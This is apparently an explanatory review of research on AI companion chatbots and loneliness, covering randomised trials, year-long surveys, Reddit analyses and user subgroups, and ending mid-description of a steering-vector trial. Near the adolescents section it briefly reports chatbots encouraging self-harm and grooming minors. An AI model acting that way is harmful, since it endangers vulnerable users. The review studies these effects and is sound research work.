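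People who found Replika humanlike tended to believe that it had helped their relationships, but anthropomorphism had no significant link with their answers to the social health questionnaire. Word-game players who ascribed more of a mind to the games also reported a greater effect on their social lives, though this correlation was weaker (0.33). Wordle is unlikely to have improved anyone's friendships by seeming humanlike, so some of the correlation probably reflects people who give high ratings to everything.

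Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had carried on, and 65 people from each group replied. Forty of the word-game players (62%) had continued after the trial, compared with 14 of the Replika users (22%). By the time of the survey, 26 people were still playing the games and six were still using Replika. Interest was similarly low when Li and colleagues left their chat rooms open for an extra week. Li told Hepburn that 33% of the human pairs kept talking, compared with 14% of the students with Sam and 3% of the diary group.

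So a few weeks of daily chatting doesn't seem to make the average person dependent on a companion. That is reassuring about people who try one for pay, but we can infer much less about people who keep using one, because the six who did are too few to study separately.

### Voice, topic and time spent

The largest of these trials, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), compared different ways of using the same chatbot. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and separately to personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning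 use that resembles an addiction.

Fang and colleagues have changed their published conclusions. In the first version, from March 2025, they reported that participants were less lonely on average at the end, especially those who had talked to the engaging voice. News coverage repeated this claim, and it is still easy to find. In the current abstract, they report that "no significant effects were detected from experimental conditions". The later version replaces the first, so this trial no longer offers evidence that an engaging voice reduces loneliness.

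The average fall in loneliness was not strong evidence, because it was tiny (a coefficient of −0.02) and every participant used ChatGPT, so nobody can tell whether loneliness would have fallen without it. The comparisons between groups are more informative. If feeling heard reduced lasting loneliness, a month of personal conversations should have helped more than a month of impersonal ones, but the researchers detected no such difference. However, the two kinds of conversation may not have felt very different. ChatGPT can use a friendly tone even when discussing a recipe, and participants averaged only a little over five minutes a day.

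Fang and colleagues' other main finding was that people who chose to use the chatbot more had "consistently worse outcomes", whichever group they were in. In the first version, these were more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and less time with other people. Guingrich and Graziano note that these links were small, with coefficients of 0.06 at most.

The researchers randomly assigned people to type or speak, but let them choose how long to chat. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a break-up in the second week could still have led someone both to chat longer and to feel lonelier. Heavier use might also have made people lonelier, and the trial can't separate these explanations. Separating them would require randomly assigning some people to five minutes a day and others to an hour.

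### An app that encourages contact with people

Flourish is a student app built around a chatbot called Sunnie. Sunnie starts a session by asking about the user's mood and chatting briefly, then suggests an exercise, such as writing down three good things that happened, going on a mindful walk or paying someone a compliment. The app awards badges for completing exercises and sends a weekly summary. Sunnie is therefore more like a coach than a friend like Replika.

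Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish with 486 undergraduates at two US universities and a community college in autumn 2024. They gave the app to a randomly chosen half, whom they asked to use it at least two days a week, and put the other half on a waiting list. Every two weeks for six weeks, students filled in questionnaires that included the three-question UCLA scale.

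Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, slightly faster among students with the app. The effect was small (a standardised coefficient of −0.03) and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Students with the app also felt a greater sense of belonging, and by week six they reported more positive feelings than the control group (d = 0.33). The app had no significant effect on anxiety, depression, stress or negative feelings in general. The researchers attribute this partly to light use and the students' fairly good mental health at the start.

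Several features of the trial make the benefit less certain. The team tested many outcomes, and apart from positive feelings, most of the significant results had p-values between 0.03 and 0.05, so correcting for the number of tests could have made them non-significant. Students on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing, and those with the app might have felt better because someone had offered them help. Only 43% of those with the app used it on two or more days a week throughout. Two of the authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and owns shares in it.

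If the effect on loneliness is real, it may come more from the exercises than from the conversations. Cachia and colleagues suspect that encouraging students to act, for example by thanking someone, contributed. Students who compliment a classmate may get a friendly response and perhaps make a friend. This explanation would fit Li and colleagues' results, since in both trials the students who became less lonely had a reason to contact other people. But Cachia and colleagues didn't test Sunnie and the exercises separately, so they can't show which part helped.

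### Why short-term relief and no lasting change can both be true

De Freitas and colleagues found relief after every kind of caring chat they tested, and the longer trials mostly found no change. The results look contradictory only if both kinds of study asked the same question. The longer trials compared chatbots with quite different things:

| Trial | Length | Chatbot compared with | Lasting loneliness |
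| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li, Folk and colleagues | 2 weeks | One-sentence diary, or texting a student | Same as diary; fell most with a student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No significant difference |
| Cachia and colleagues | 6 weeks | Waiting list | Fell slightly more with the app |

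A chatbot can easily seem helpful when compared with fifteen minutes of doing nothing, which made people lonelier. A benefit is harder to show against a diary or a word game, since either gives people something to do each day. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial compared chatbots only with one another and also found no effect on psychosocial health. None of these comparisons contradicts the finding that people feel better just after a chat.

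The relief in De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment, about 6 points out of 100, had gone by the next day's session. If it lasted two hours, the benefit would average less than 1 point over sixteen waking hours. That would barely show up on a questionnaire about how often someone generally feels left out, even in a large trial. To change the answers, the relief would have to last much longer or lead to something else that lasts.

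Two students who talk may go on to meet for lunch, and each lunch makes the next one more likely. Sam remembered earlier conversations, so its chats with a student could also build on one another, but they couldn't lead to meeting in person. The difference between short-term and lasting effects is clearest in Li's own trial, where students had less negative mood after chatting with Sam, but the same students were no less lonely than the diary group at the end.

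The longer trials also assigned people to use a chatbot. People who chose a companion because they wanted company might benefit more than these volunteers, because they have fewer alternatives or enjoy the conversations more. They might also be harmed more, if the chatbot takes up evenings they would otherwise have spent with friends. Trials that give chatbots to new users can't determine whether either is true.

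In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. All of them had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

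Loneliness fell by about 0.10 SD more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks. That group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from giving it up, but how many minutes a day they used it made no difference. As in the trials that gave people chatbots, the researchers found no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

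Of these people, 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest social displacement, in which a chatbot takes the place of contact with other people, even when the user only wants a recipe or an idea for work. Some participants described asking relatives or colleagues instead of ChatGPT. Social displacement is a possible drawback of AI assistants in general, but this finding doesn't show what would happen if someone gave up a companion they talked to every night. They might see more of their friends, or just miss the companion.

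The trial also has limitations. Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and people who give something up for two weeks may look for signs that it did them good. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), though the estimates were similar after the researchers adjusted for this. The researchers accepted only people who were willing to stop using AI for $40 a week. The users most attached to a chatbot would probably have refused, so the trial is least informative about them.

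## What happens to regular users over a year?

Trials that give volunteers a chatbot for a few weeks provide little evidence about people who chose one themselves and kept using it. Researchers have studied those people by surveying the same users over a year, comparing users' online posts before and after they took up a companion, and paying users to stop. Much of this work bears on social displacement, which can explain loneliness only if the chatbot reduces users' contact with people and the reduced contact makes them lonelier.

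The opposite could also happen. Someone who finishes her paperwork early with an assistant's help has the evening free for friends.

### Which comes first, loneliness or chatbot use?

Folk and Dunn, two of the researchers behind the trial with the chatbot Sam, also ran a year-long survey. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), they questioned adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, four months apart. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. They were 40 years old on average, and half lived in the UK.

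In each survey, participants reported how often in the past four months they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as getting advice on life decisions, having regular social conversations or seeking company. They also reported how emotionally isolated they had felt over the same period and completed a broader measure of social connection. In each survey, 26% to 30% had used a chatbot socially. The average frequency of social use didn't change significantly over the year.

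People who felt more isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more at the next, and those whose use increased tended to feel more isolated four months later. On the broader measure of connection, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not predict a significant drop in connection.

The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, because only the first finding appeared with both measures. That finding also means that some of the extra loneliness among chatbot users in one-off surveys like Gallup's probably predates their chatbot use.

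The interpretation of the second link depends on why the two measures disagree. Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that feelings of isolation come and go, while social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves. "We wouldn't necessarily expect it to reshape our whole self-image," she said. If so, a user might feel more alone for a few months and still believe, correctly, that she has good friends.

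The result could also be due to chance. The study measured isolation with a single question, so a careless answer couldn't be averaged out by others, and the researchers looked at several links without choosing one in advance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. It's also possible that chatbots do reduce social connection but four months is too short for such a stable measure to show it.

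If chatbots were displacing friendships, the loss should eventually appear on the broader measure, but over this year it didn't. The results fit a modest increase in feeling alone better than a loss of relationships.

Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, in case these explained both the isolation and the chatbot use. Breakups tended to precede lower social connection but not more chatbot use, so breakups probably don't explain the pattern. A more gradual change, such as a slide into depression, still could.

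### A year with Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at time with other people. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Every participant had used the app for more than a month and talked to at least three characters, and half had used it for over a year.

The team measured use by interaction intensity, companionship use and self-disclosure. Interaction intensity, the main measure, combined seven questions on topics such as daily chat time, the number of chatbots people felt able to discuss private matters with, and whether chatting had become part of their routine. Well-being was the average of six ratings, covering life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support from others.

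Use tended to persist. People whose use was 1 SD more intense at the start were 0.43 SD higher on intensity a year later, and they also used chatbots more for companionship (0.32 SD) and disclosed more (0.28 SD). Of the 439 people who returned to the study, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using chatbots, and intensive users were much less likely to stop. Among the 331 who were still using them, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

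Chatbot use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. At the follow-up, however, people who used chatbots more intensively reported somewhat lower well-being, even after the analysis accounted for their earlier well-being. The researchers are referring to this second result when they associate sustained use with lower well-being.

They then tested whether in-person contact could explain the link. At the follow-up, people who were 1 SD higher on intensity spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person. Each additional SD of time with others went with about 0.14 SD higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives the size of the path from chatbot use through contact to well-being:

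−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 SD

Based on the spread of the answers, 0.02 SD is about 0.03 points on the seven-point well-being scale, which is too small a difference for anyone to notice in their own life. The paths for companionship use and self-disclosure were the same size.

Zhang and colleagues' estimates suggest that lower in-person contact explains less than a third of the link between chatbot use and well-being, although they conclude that it is the main explanation. After they accounted for contact, intensity of use still had a direct link with well-being of −0.06 SD, more than twice the size of the indirect link through contact. The direct link was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07), but that does not mean it had disappeared.

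The bigger problem is that the analysis took chatbot use, contact and well-being from the same follow-up survey, so the order in which they changed is unknown. For example, a user who lost an office job a month before the survey might stop seeing his colleagues, whom the contact question counts, feel worse and chat more. He would fit the displacement path even though the chatbot hadn't caused him to see fewer people. The first survey didn't ask about in-person contact, so the team couldn't check whether heavy users had always seen fewer people.

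The researchers tried to address the timing by replacing follow-up use with simulated values that mixed each person's use at the start and at the end. The link between use and well-being stayed negative, which they take as a sign that the result is robust. But the link weakened as the simulated values gave more weight to use at the start, which would also happen if people chat more when they are already unhappy.

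Only 37% of the original participants came back. Most of the loss occurred because about 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them. Those who returned had used chatbots less intensively at the start and had been less happy. The researchers adjusted for this by using each person's first answers to estimate their chance of returning, but the adjustment can't correct for differences that the first survey didn't record.

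The dropout also makes the published averages easy to misread as a marked decline in life satisfaction. The mean was 4.99 among all 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the less happy group who returned for the second.

The study still improves on the group's earlier one-off survey of Character.AI users. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* covered that survey and drew attention to people with small social networks. The later study shows that many people keep using these chatbots for a year and that the heavier users at that point see somewhat less of other people, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot is the reason.

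### What Replika users wrote on Reddit

The main part of *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, by Yunhao Yuan and colleagues, uses Reddit posts rather than questionnaires. The researchers found people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" and compared their posts in the year before they first appeared in a Replika forum with their posts in the year after. The comparison groups were Reddit users who posted about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, users who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and users who posted about neither.

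This quasi-experiment imitates a randomised trial, but people chose for themselves whether to use Replika. The team estimated from each person's earlier posts how likely that person was to be a Replika user, then compared people with similar likelihoods. This left 1,984 Replika users and between about 5,700 and 6,800 people in each comparison group. The team then subtracted the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users. For example, if lonely posts rose from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.4% in a comparison group, the estimated effect would be 0.6 percentage points.

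Software classified the posts after training on forums about loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts. The share of posts with signs of loneliness rose 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points more among Replika users than in the other groups. The difference was 0.6 to 1.4 points for signs of suicidal thoughts and 1.3 to 1.8 points for signs of depression. The results for anxiety were mixed. Replika users also wrote more about relationships.

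Yuan and colleagues also report the gaps in relative terms, which makes them look much larger. Lonely language was 63% to 106% higher among Replika users than in the comparison groups. But the published changes imply that it rose by only about 3% among Replika users, while it fell by 30% to 47% in the comparison groups. Most of the gap therefore comes from the comparison groups expressing less loneliness in what they wrote.

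Part of that fall may come from the matching. The comparison users were chosen to resemble Replika users, a fairly lonely group, so they had to have written a lot of lonely posts in the first year. Some of them were probably having a bad year, and their posts would have returned to normal without any help. Signs of suicidal thoughts are harder to explain this way, because they rose by about 12% among the Replika users themselves.

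Even that rise has other possible causes. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that, in interviews accompanying the analysis, people often said they had turned to a companion during a period of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. One man whose partner had died chose a character that resembled her. A death shortly before someone starts using Replika would make their later posts sadder, and matching people by their posts from the previous year can't remove that effect.

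The choice of forum could also affect the results. The researchers collected each person's whole Reddit history, which presumably includes posts in the Replika forums. Someone who writes there that she was lonely until she met her Replika might count as lonely, even if she now feels better. Replika also abruptly removed erotic role-play in early 2023, which distressed many users, and some people may have joined the forums because of it.

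Given these problems, "causal" is too strong a word for the study, though HIIT, a Finnish research institute, describes it as one of the first causal examinations of the long-term effects. The study is good evidence that people who post about their Replika show more distress than similar Reddit users in the following year. It doesn't measure how much time they spend with others. The closest measure is how often they replied to other Reddit users compared with starting their own posts, which fell relative to two of the three comparison groups.

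### How withdrawal might happen

The 18 interviews are more useful for understanding how displacement could work. One woman said of her social life, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." She had tried to put human contact first, but usually ended up alone in bed, chatting with Replika. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, told HIIT that an always supportive companion "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships", which take effort and can go wrong. Messaging Replika takes little effort and always gets a kind reply, while a friend might not answer an invitation. After months of using Replika, inviting a friend may feel riskier than it used to.

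Disapproval can add to this withdrawal. One person said that most people she had tried to introduce to chatbots reacted badly, and another said that his family and friends complained about how much he chatted. Yuan and colleagues suggest that such reactions lead some users to reach out to others less. If so, the withdrawal would come partly from the companion and partly from how other people treat its users.

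Other interviewees used chatbots to get closer to people. A man whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out tried out what he wanted to say on a character that resembled her, and found that this helped him organize his thoughts. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment that gives some support for this use. Dunn's team asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have, and those who prepared for it with AI were more likely to have the conversation than those who used AI for something unrelated.

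The interviewees were active companion users, mostly recruited through online user communities, so their interviews can't show how common either pattern is. The sample left out people who had tried a companion and lost interest, and people who had replaced one with a busy social life.

### What changes when people stop

Zhao and colleagues, who paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, ran the only one of the four studies that used random assignment. The experiment lasted weeks, but its participants were established users, and it measured their contact with other people repeatedly. The 0.10 SD reduction in loneliness after the two-week break would be about 1 point on the 20-to-80 UCLA scale if the SD were 10.

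The two-week group also reported more frequent in-person interactions (0.18 SD) and more social support (0.10 SD) than the group that gave up AI for one day. In short daily surveys, they reported interacting with more people, and this difference grew over the two weeks.

Averaged over the whole period, people who gave up AI spent 0.13 SD more time socialising, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08). The paper's abstract reports a significant increase, but the significant result was that the gap between the groups grew over time. This makes sense if people need some days to change their habits, but the evidence that they met more people is stronger than the evidence that they spent more time socialising.

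Time spent working didn't change significantly when users lost the assistant. At least for these users, this counts against the idea that assistants free people to socialise by shortening their working day.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether changes in social life after one week helped explain loneliness at the end of the study. More time with others accounted for a reduction in loneliness of about 0.03 SD, and greater satisfaction with social interactions for about 0.05 SD. The study didn't assign people to socialise more, so some may have gone out more because they were already becoming less lonely. The larger figure for satisfaction is also consistent with AI use making people enjoy company less without reducing how much of it they have.

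When the team asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed, 42% of the answers described an improvement and 42% described little or no change. About 9% described a negative or mixed change. Only 8% explicitly mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have got from AI. Slightly more mentioned having free time or fewer distractions, which could result from giving up almost any screen activity.

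At the follow-up two weeks later, people who had taken the longer break said they were still using AI less than the others, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups. The records came from only 326 people and varied a lot, so there may have been a real difference that they didn't show. But if people overstated how much they had cut down, they may also have overstated how much less lonely they felt.

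In the experiment's favour, the researchers registered their prediction about loneliness in advance, so a chance result is less likely than in an exploratory study. About a fifth of the two-week participants who finished used AI at some point during the ban, which would tend to make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

### How far do these studies support social displacement?

To show that AI companions displace human contact, a study would need to look at companion users, measure their contact with other people, and establish that the companions caused any decline. None of the studies does all three.

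| Study | Use for company? | Random assignment? | Contact with other people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Folk and Dunn | Yes | No | Only how isolated or connected people felt |
| Zhang and colleagues | Often | No | One question, at follow-up only |
| Yuan and colleagues | Yes | No | Only activity on Reddit |
| Zhao and colleagues | Rarely | Yes | Measured repeatedly |

The evidence that AI use displaces human contact is strongest for general-purpose assistants used for everyday tasks. One randomised experiment found that people had more contact with others and felt less lonely when they stopped using ChatGPT, though the effects were small. Most participants had used it mainly for productivity, so they chiefly lost a source of answers. A man who can't ask ChatGPT how to cook lentils may ring his mother instead, and they will probably talk about other things too.

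Although an AI companion competes directly with friends, it doesn't necessarily reduce the time a user spends with them. Someone who talks to Replika at two in the morning may have had nobody else to talk to, in which case the chat displaces only sleep or television. But a companion might also remove the loneliness that would have pushed someone to join a club or call an old friend.

The benefit of stopping varied with how long people had been using ChatGPT, but not with how much time they spent on it each day. This is some evidence against the simplest version of displacement, in which every hour with a chatbot is an hour less with people. If that were the main process, the heaviest daily users should have gained most from stopping. The finding fits better with people gradually getting into the habit of asking the chatbot first. Zhao and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but people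 who adopted ChatGPT early may differ from later users in other ways.

In the companion studies, heavier or more committed users tend to be worse off in some respect. Folk and Dunn found that loneliness also leads people to chatbots, so some of this pattern would exist even if companions displaced no human contact. Displacement is a reasonable explanation for part of the rest, and the interviews show that it happens to some people. It remains unproven as an explanation for the average companion user, and the one study that estimated its effect on well-being found a very small one.

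A better test would have people who use Replika or Character.AI every night take a break like the one in Zhao and colleagues' study. Some people Yuan and colleagues interviewed dreaded losing their companions, so the researchers would need to follow participants long enough to separate the distress of the loss from any benefit of seeing more of their friends.

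## Which users gain and which are put at risk?

An average effect near zero can mean that AI companions do little for anyone, or that the benefits to some people roughly offset the harm to others. Suppose 100 people talk to a companion every day for a month. Forty have close friends and become 3 points less lonely on the UCLA scale, forty don't change, and twenty have nobody to confide in and become 6 points lonelier. The gains and losses both total 120 points, so the average change is zero. If the study had instead recruited fifty people with close friends and only ten with nobody to confide in, average loneliness would have fallen by 0.9 points.

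Trials can test whether AI companions affect some users differently from others, but they need many participants. In a trial split evenly between isolated and well-connected people, detecting a difference in effect between the two groups takes about four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial was too small to reliably detect a small overall effect, let alone a difference that small between groups. Most of the evidence on who gains and who loses therefore comes from surveys.

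### People who go to Character.AI for company

Before their one-year follow-up, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Stanford HAI reports that 244 of them also donated chat transcripts. The survey results appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version, reports 237 donors and gives the full tables.

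Only 11.8% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Emotional or social support came up in 80% of the donated chat sessions, and romantic or intimate role-play in 68%. Some of this may be fiction, since people use Character.AI to act out stories, and a character who comforts the hero isn't necessarily comforting the user. The donated chats may also be unrepresentative, since participants chose which ones to share. Still, asking people only for their main reason will probably miss many who get some company from a chatbot.

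People who mainly wanted companionship scored 0.48 points lower on well-being, apparently on a seven-point scale, than people who used chatbots just as intensively for other reasons. The team also tested whether intensity of use and self-disclosure had different links with well-being in these two groups. Adding up the published coefficients gives the following differences in well-being:

| | Mainly for companionship | Mainly for another reason |
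| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 SD more intensive use | −0.01 | +0.30 |
| 1 SD more self-disclosure | −0.30 | +0.08 |

More intensive use was associated with higher well-being among most users, but not among those who came for companionship. Disclosing more was associated with lower well-being only in the companionship group. That group had only about 130 people, and neither difference between the groups was statistically significant when the researchers classified people by how they described their relationships instead of by their stated reason for use.

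Stanford HAI's summary says that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small social networks, most strongly when companionship was their main motive. The tables in the earlier version show almost the reverse. Among people with networks 1 standard deviation (SD) smaller than average, 1 SD more intensive use went with 0.36 points higher well-being, compared with 0.14 points among those with networks 1 SD larger than average. People with small networks had much lower well-being in general, so isolated heavy users were worse off than well-connected heavy users, but not worse off than isolated people who used chatbots less. The link between seeking companionship and lower well-being was also about the same regardless of network size.

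A survey taken at one time cannot show whether the companionship or the low well-being came first. The most revealing chats often dealt with emotional distress (61%) or suicidal thoughts (18%), and people may well have disclosed so much because they were already in trouble. Diyi Yang, who led the research, told Stanford HAI that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", but this survey can't support that causal claim.

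### Seven kinds of user

In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. The most common chatbots were Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The researchers then used a clustering program to sort users with similar answers into seven profiles. The table shows how far each profile was from the average user, in standard deviations.

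| Profile | Share of users | Loneliness | Problematic use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23% | −0.63 | −0.28 |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18% | −0.24 | +0.75 |
| Lonely light users | 15% | +0.60 | 0.00 |
| Lonely moderate users | 14% | +0.68 | +0.59 |
| AI-wary light users | 12% | −0.54 | −1.00 |
| Socially challenged frequent users | 11% | +0.70 | +0.14 |
| Disengaged light users | 8% | −0.01 | −0.56 |

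The fulfilled dependent users had the longest sessions and the highest problematic use, yet they were less lonely than average and said that chatbots had improved their dealings with people. The lonely moderate users had almost as much problematic use, but were very lonely, had few social contacts and preferred chatbots to people. A researcher or an app that looked only at signs of dependence would have trouble telling these two groups apart.

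Liu and colleagues interpret such contrasts as similar use leading to different outcomes. But the survey measured loneliness only once, so the fulfilled users may have been less lonely from the start. The profiles also overlap heavily. On a standard measure of how well people fit their own group, which runs from −1 to 1, the average was −0.04, so a typical person fitted a neighbouring profile about as well. The profiles usefully describe common combinations of traits, but other researchers might divide the same people differently. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) found five profiles among 467 users, ranging from people who treated AI as a tool to people who felt a close bond with it. Those with closer bonds felt more cared for and connected, but the profiles were only weakly related to loneliness.

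Across all 404 people in the study by Liu and colleagues, the best predictor of loneliness was neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel negative emotions. People who were 1 SD higher in neuroticism were 0.36 SD lonelier, after the researchers accounted for the other factors. Those with larger social networks, meaning more people they could count on, were less lonely (−0.32 SD), as were more agreeable people (−0.15 SD), while those with more problematic use were lonelier (0.17 SD). Session length had no significant link with loneliness in this model, and neither did frequency of use when the researchers checked it separately.

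### Do the well connected gain most?

"How AI companions could deepen social inequality" (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026), by Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, researchers in Singapore, builds a theory from existing studies and doesn't report a new experiment. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), the paper argues that people with plenty of family and friends use companions as a supplement, for example to rehearse a hard conversation or to calm down until a friend is free. Isolated people use them as a substitute, so they get less practice with people and may gradually lose social skills, which makes human company harder to find. On this theory, companions benefit the people who started with the most support and leave those with the least further behind.

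Early research on internet use found this pattern too. In 1998, a team led by the psychologist Robert Kraut reported that new internet users had become slightly lonelier and more depressed. According to SmarterArticles, most of the harm had faded when the team returned to the same households. In a second, larger sample, however, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less support. The comparison is imperfect because the internet of the 1990s connected lonely people with other people, which an AI companion may not do. The first result faded, which is also a reason to be careful with early findings about AI.

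The evidence supports the first part of the Singapore argument better than the rest. Isolated people are somewhat more likely to use chatbots for company. In the Stanford survey, people whose social networks were 1 SD smaller were 3 percentage points more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, and they disclosed slightly more about themselves. Network size was not linked to how intensively people used chatbots overall. Folk and Dunn's finding that isolation comes before heavier social use of chatbots also supports the first part of the argument.

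It is less clear whether connected people benefit more, as the theory predicts. Among Hu's Chinese students, chatbot support predicted lower loneliness only for those with strong support from family and friends, which fits the theory. Two other results run against it. In the Stanford tables, intensive use had a more positive link with well-being among people with small networks. In Liu and colleagues' survey, longer sessions were associated with slightly more loneliness among people who particularly liked the company of someone close to them, though this result only just reached statistical significance.

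The loss of social skills is a prediction, since none of these studies measured people's social skills before and after they took up a companion. A fair test would follow isolated and well-connected users for several years and check whether the gap between them grew faster than it did among similar people without companions. Zhang Qiyang warns only that, without safeguards, companions "risk reinforcing existing social inequalities".

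Some very lonely people also say companions have helped them greatly. SmarterArticles cites a 2024 study of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% of whom were lonely. Thirty of them said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them thinking about suicide. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell what would have happened without Replika. But if even a few of the thirty were right, some of the largest benefits went to people who, according to the theory, should end up worse off.

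### Older people

Older people are an obvious group to offer AI companions to, because bereavement, illness and lower income can reduce their contact with others. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of older people without dementia, whose average age was 78. Ten studies recruited people who lived alone. Loneliness fell by an average of 0.35 SD across the ten studies with usable figures on loneliness, and depression fell by 0.46 SD across nine. No study found that either got worse.

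These figures compare people before and after they used a device, because too few studies had a usable control group. Some of the improvement might have happened without the device, and some might have come from the company of the researchers who visited to set it up. Half of the studies gave the device to 18 people or fewer. The improvement of 0.35 SD is therefore probably an overestimate of the devices' effect, and Satake and colleagues call for more rigorous trials.

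The results are also weak evidence about today's companions. Nine of the studies used robots, and others used voice assistants such as Amazon's Echo. Some devices offered reminders, singing or video calls, and video calls are a form of human contact. Only one study used a chatbot based on a large language model, and the reviewers had to leave it out of the pooled averages because it didn't report the necessary figures.

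The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to such products on principle. Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection* reports the argument that they offer older people only an illusion of connection and could deepen their isolation. Researchers could test whether they deepen isolation. A son who believes a device is keeping his mother company might visit less often, and she could then report less loneliness on a questionnaire while seeing fewer people. None of the 17 studies measured social isolation with an established scale, so they can't show whether this happens.

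### Adolescents

Even less evidence exists on outcomes for teenagers. The main trials of companions recruited adults, as did the Character.AI survey and Liu and colleagues' study. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* points out that Fang and colleagues' ChatGPT trial excluded people under 18, who are still learning basic social skills. Practice with a chatbot might help a shy fourteen-year-old, or it might replace the awkward conversations through which teenagers normally learn. Studies of adults can't show which is more common.

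The best recent studies of young people that measured both AI use and loneliness are the Gallup and Jed Foundation surveys. Those who used AI for company were lonelier, though the surveys can't show whether AI contributed to this. Hu followed students over time, but they were already in college and used general-purpose assistants.

AI Frontiers reports that Common Sense Media has nevertheless concluded that nobody under 18 should use AI companions, because the risks "far outweigh any potential benefits". The outcome data don't establish this for the average teenager, but the recommendation is easier to defend as a precaution against rare but severe harm. Liu and colleagues mention a teenager who died by suicide in 2024 after using Character.AI extensively, and the Stanford team cites documented cases of chatbots on such platforms encouraging self-harm and grooming underage users.

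Ordinary trials are badly suited to detecting rare, serious harms, including harms to people vulnerable to delusional beliefs. If a companion seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial that gave it to 1,000 people would have only about a 10% chance of including anyone affected, and a single case would hardly change the average. At the same rate, 2,000 people would be harmed among 20 million users, the number Character.AI reportedly had in 2024.

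## Why do people keep returning when the conversations please them less?

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but either can occur without the other. For example, someone who picks up her phone forty times in an evening may enjoy little of what she finds there.

The distinction between wanting and liking comes from research on drugs. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review a theory they first published in 1993. According to the theory, certain dopamine systems in the brain produce wanting but not liking. In some vulnerable people, drugs make these systems lastingly oversensitive, so the person wants the drug more without enjoying it more. Robinson and Berridge also consider whether the same thing happens in behavioural addictions,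 which involve no drug.

If something milder happened with AI companions, people could keep using them after the novelty wore off, whether or not it did them any good. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern in a four-week trial with 2,028 UK adults.

### Changing how warm a model is

All five versions in the trial were the same model, Llama-3.1-70B, with different amounts of relationship-seeking. As a language model processes text, it represents the conversation internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The team trained an extra list, called a steering vector, on thousands of pairs of replies in which one reply invited a bond and the other avoided it. Adding the vector to the activations makes the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the second kind more likely:

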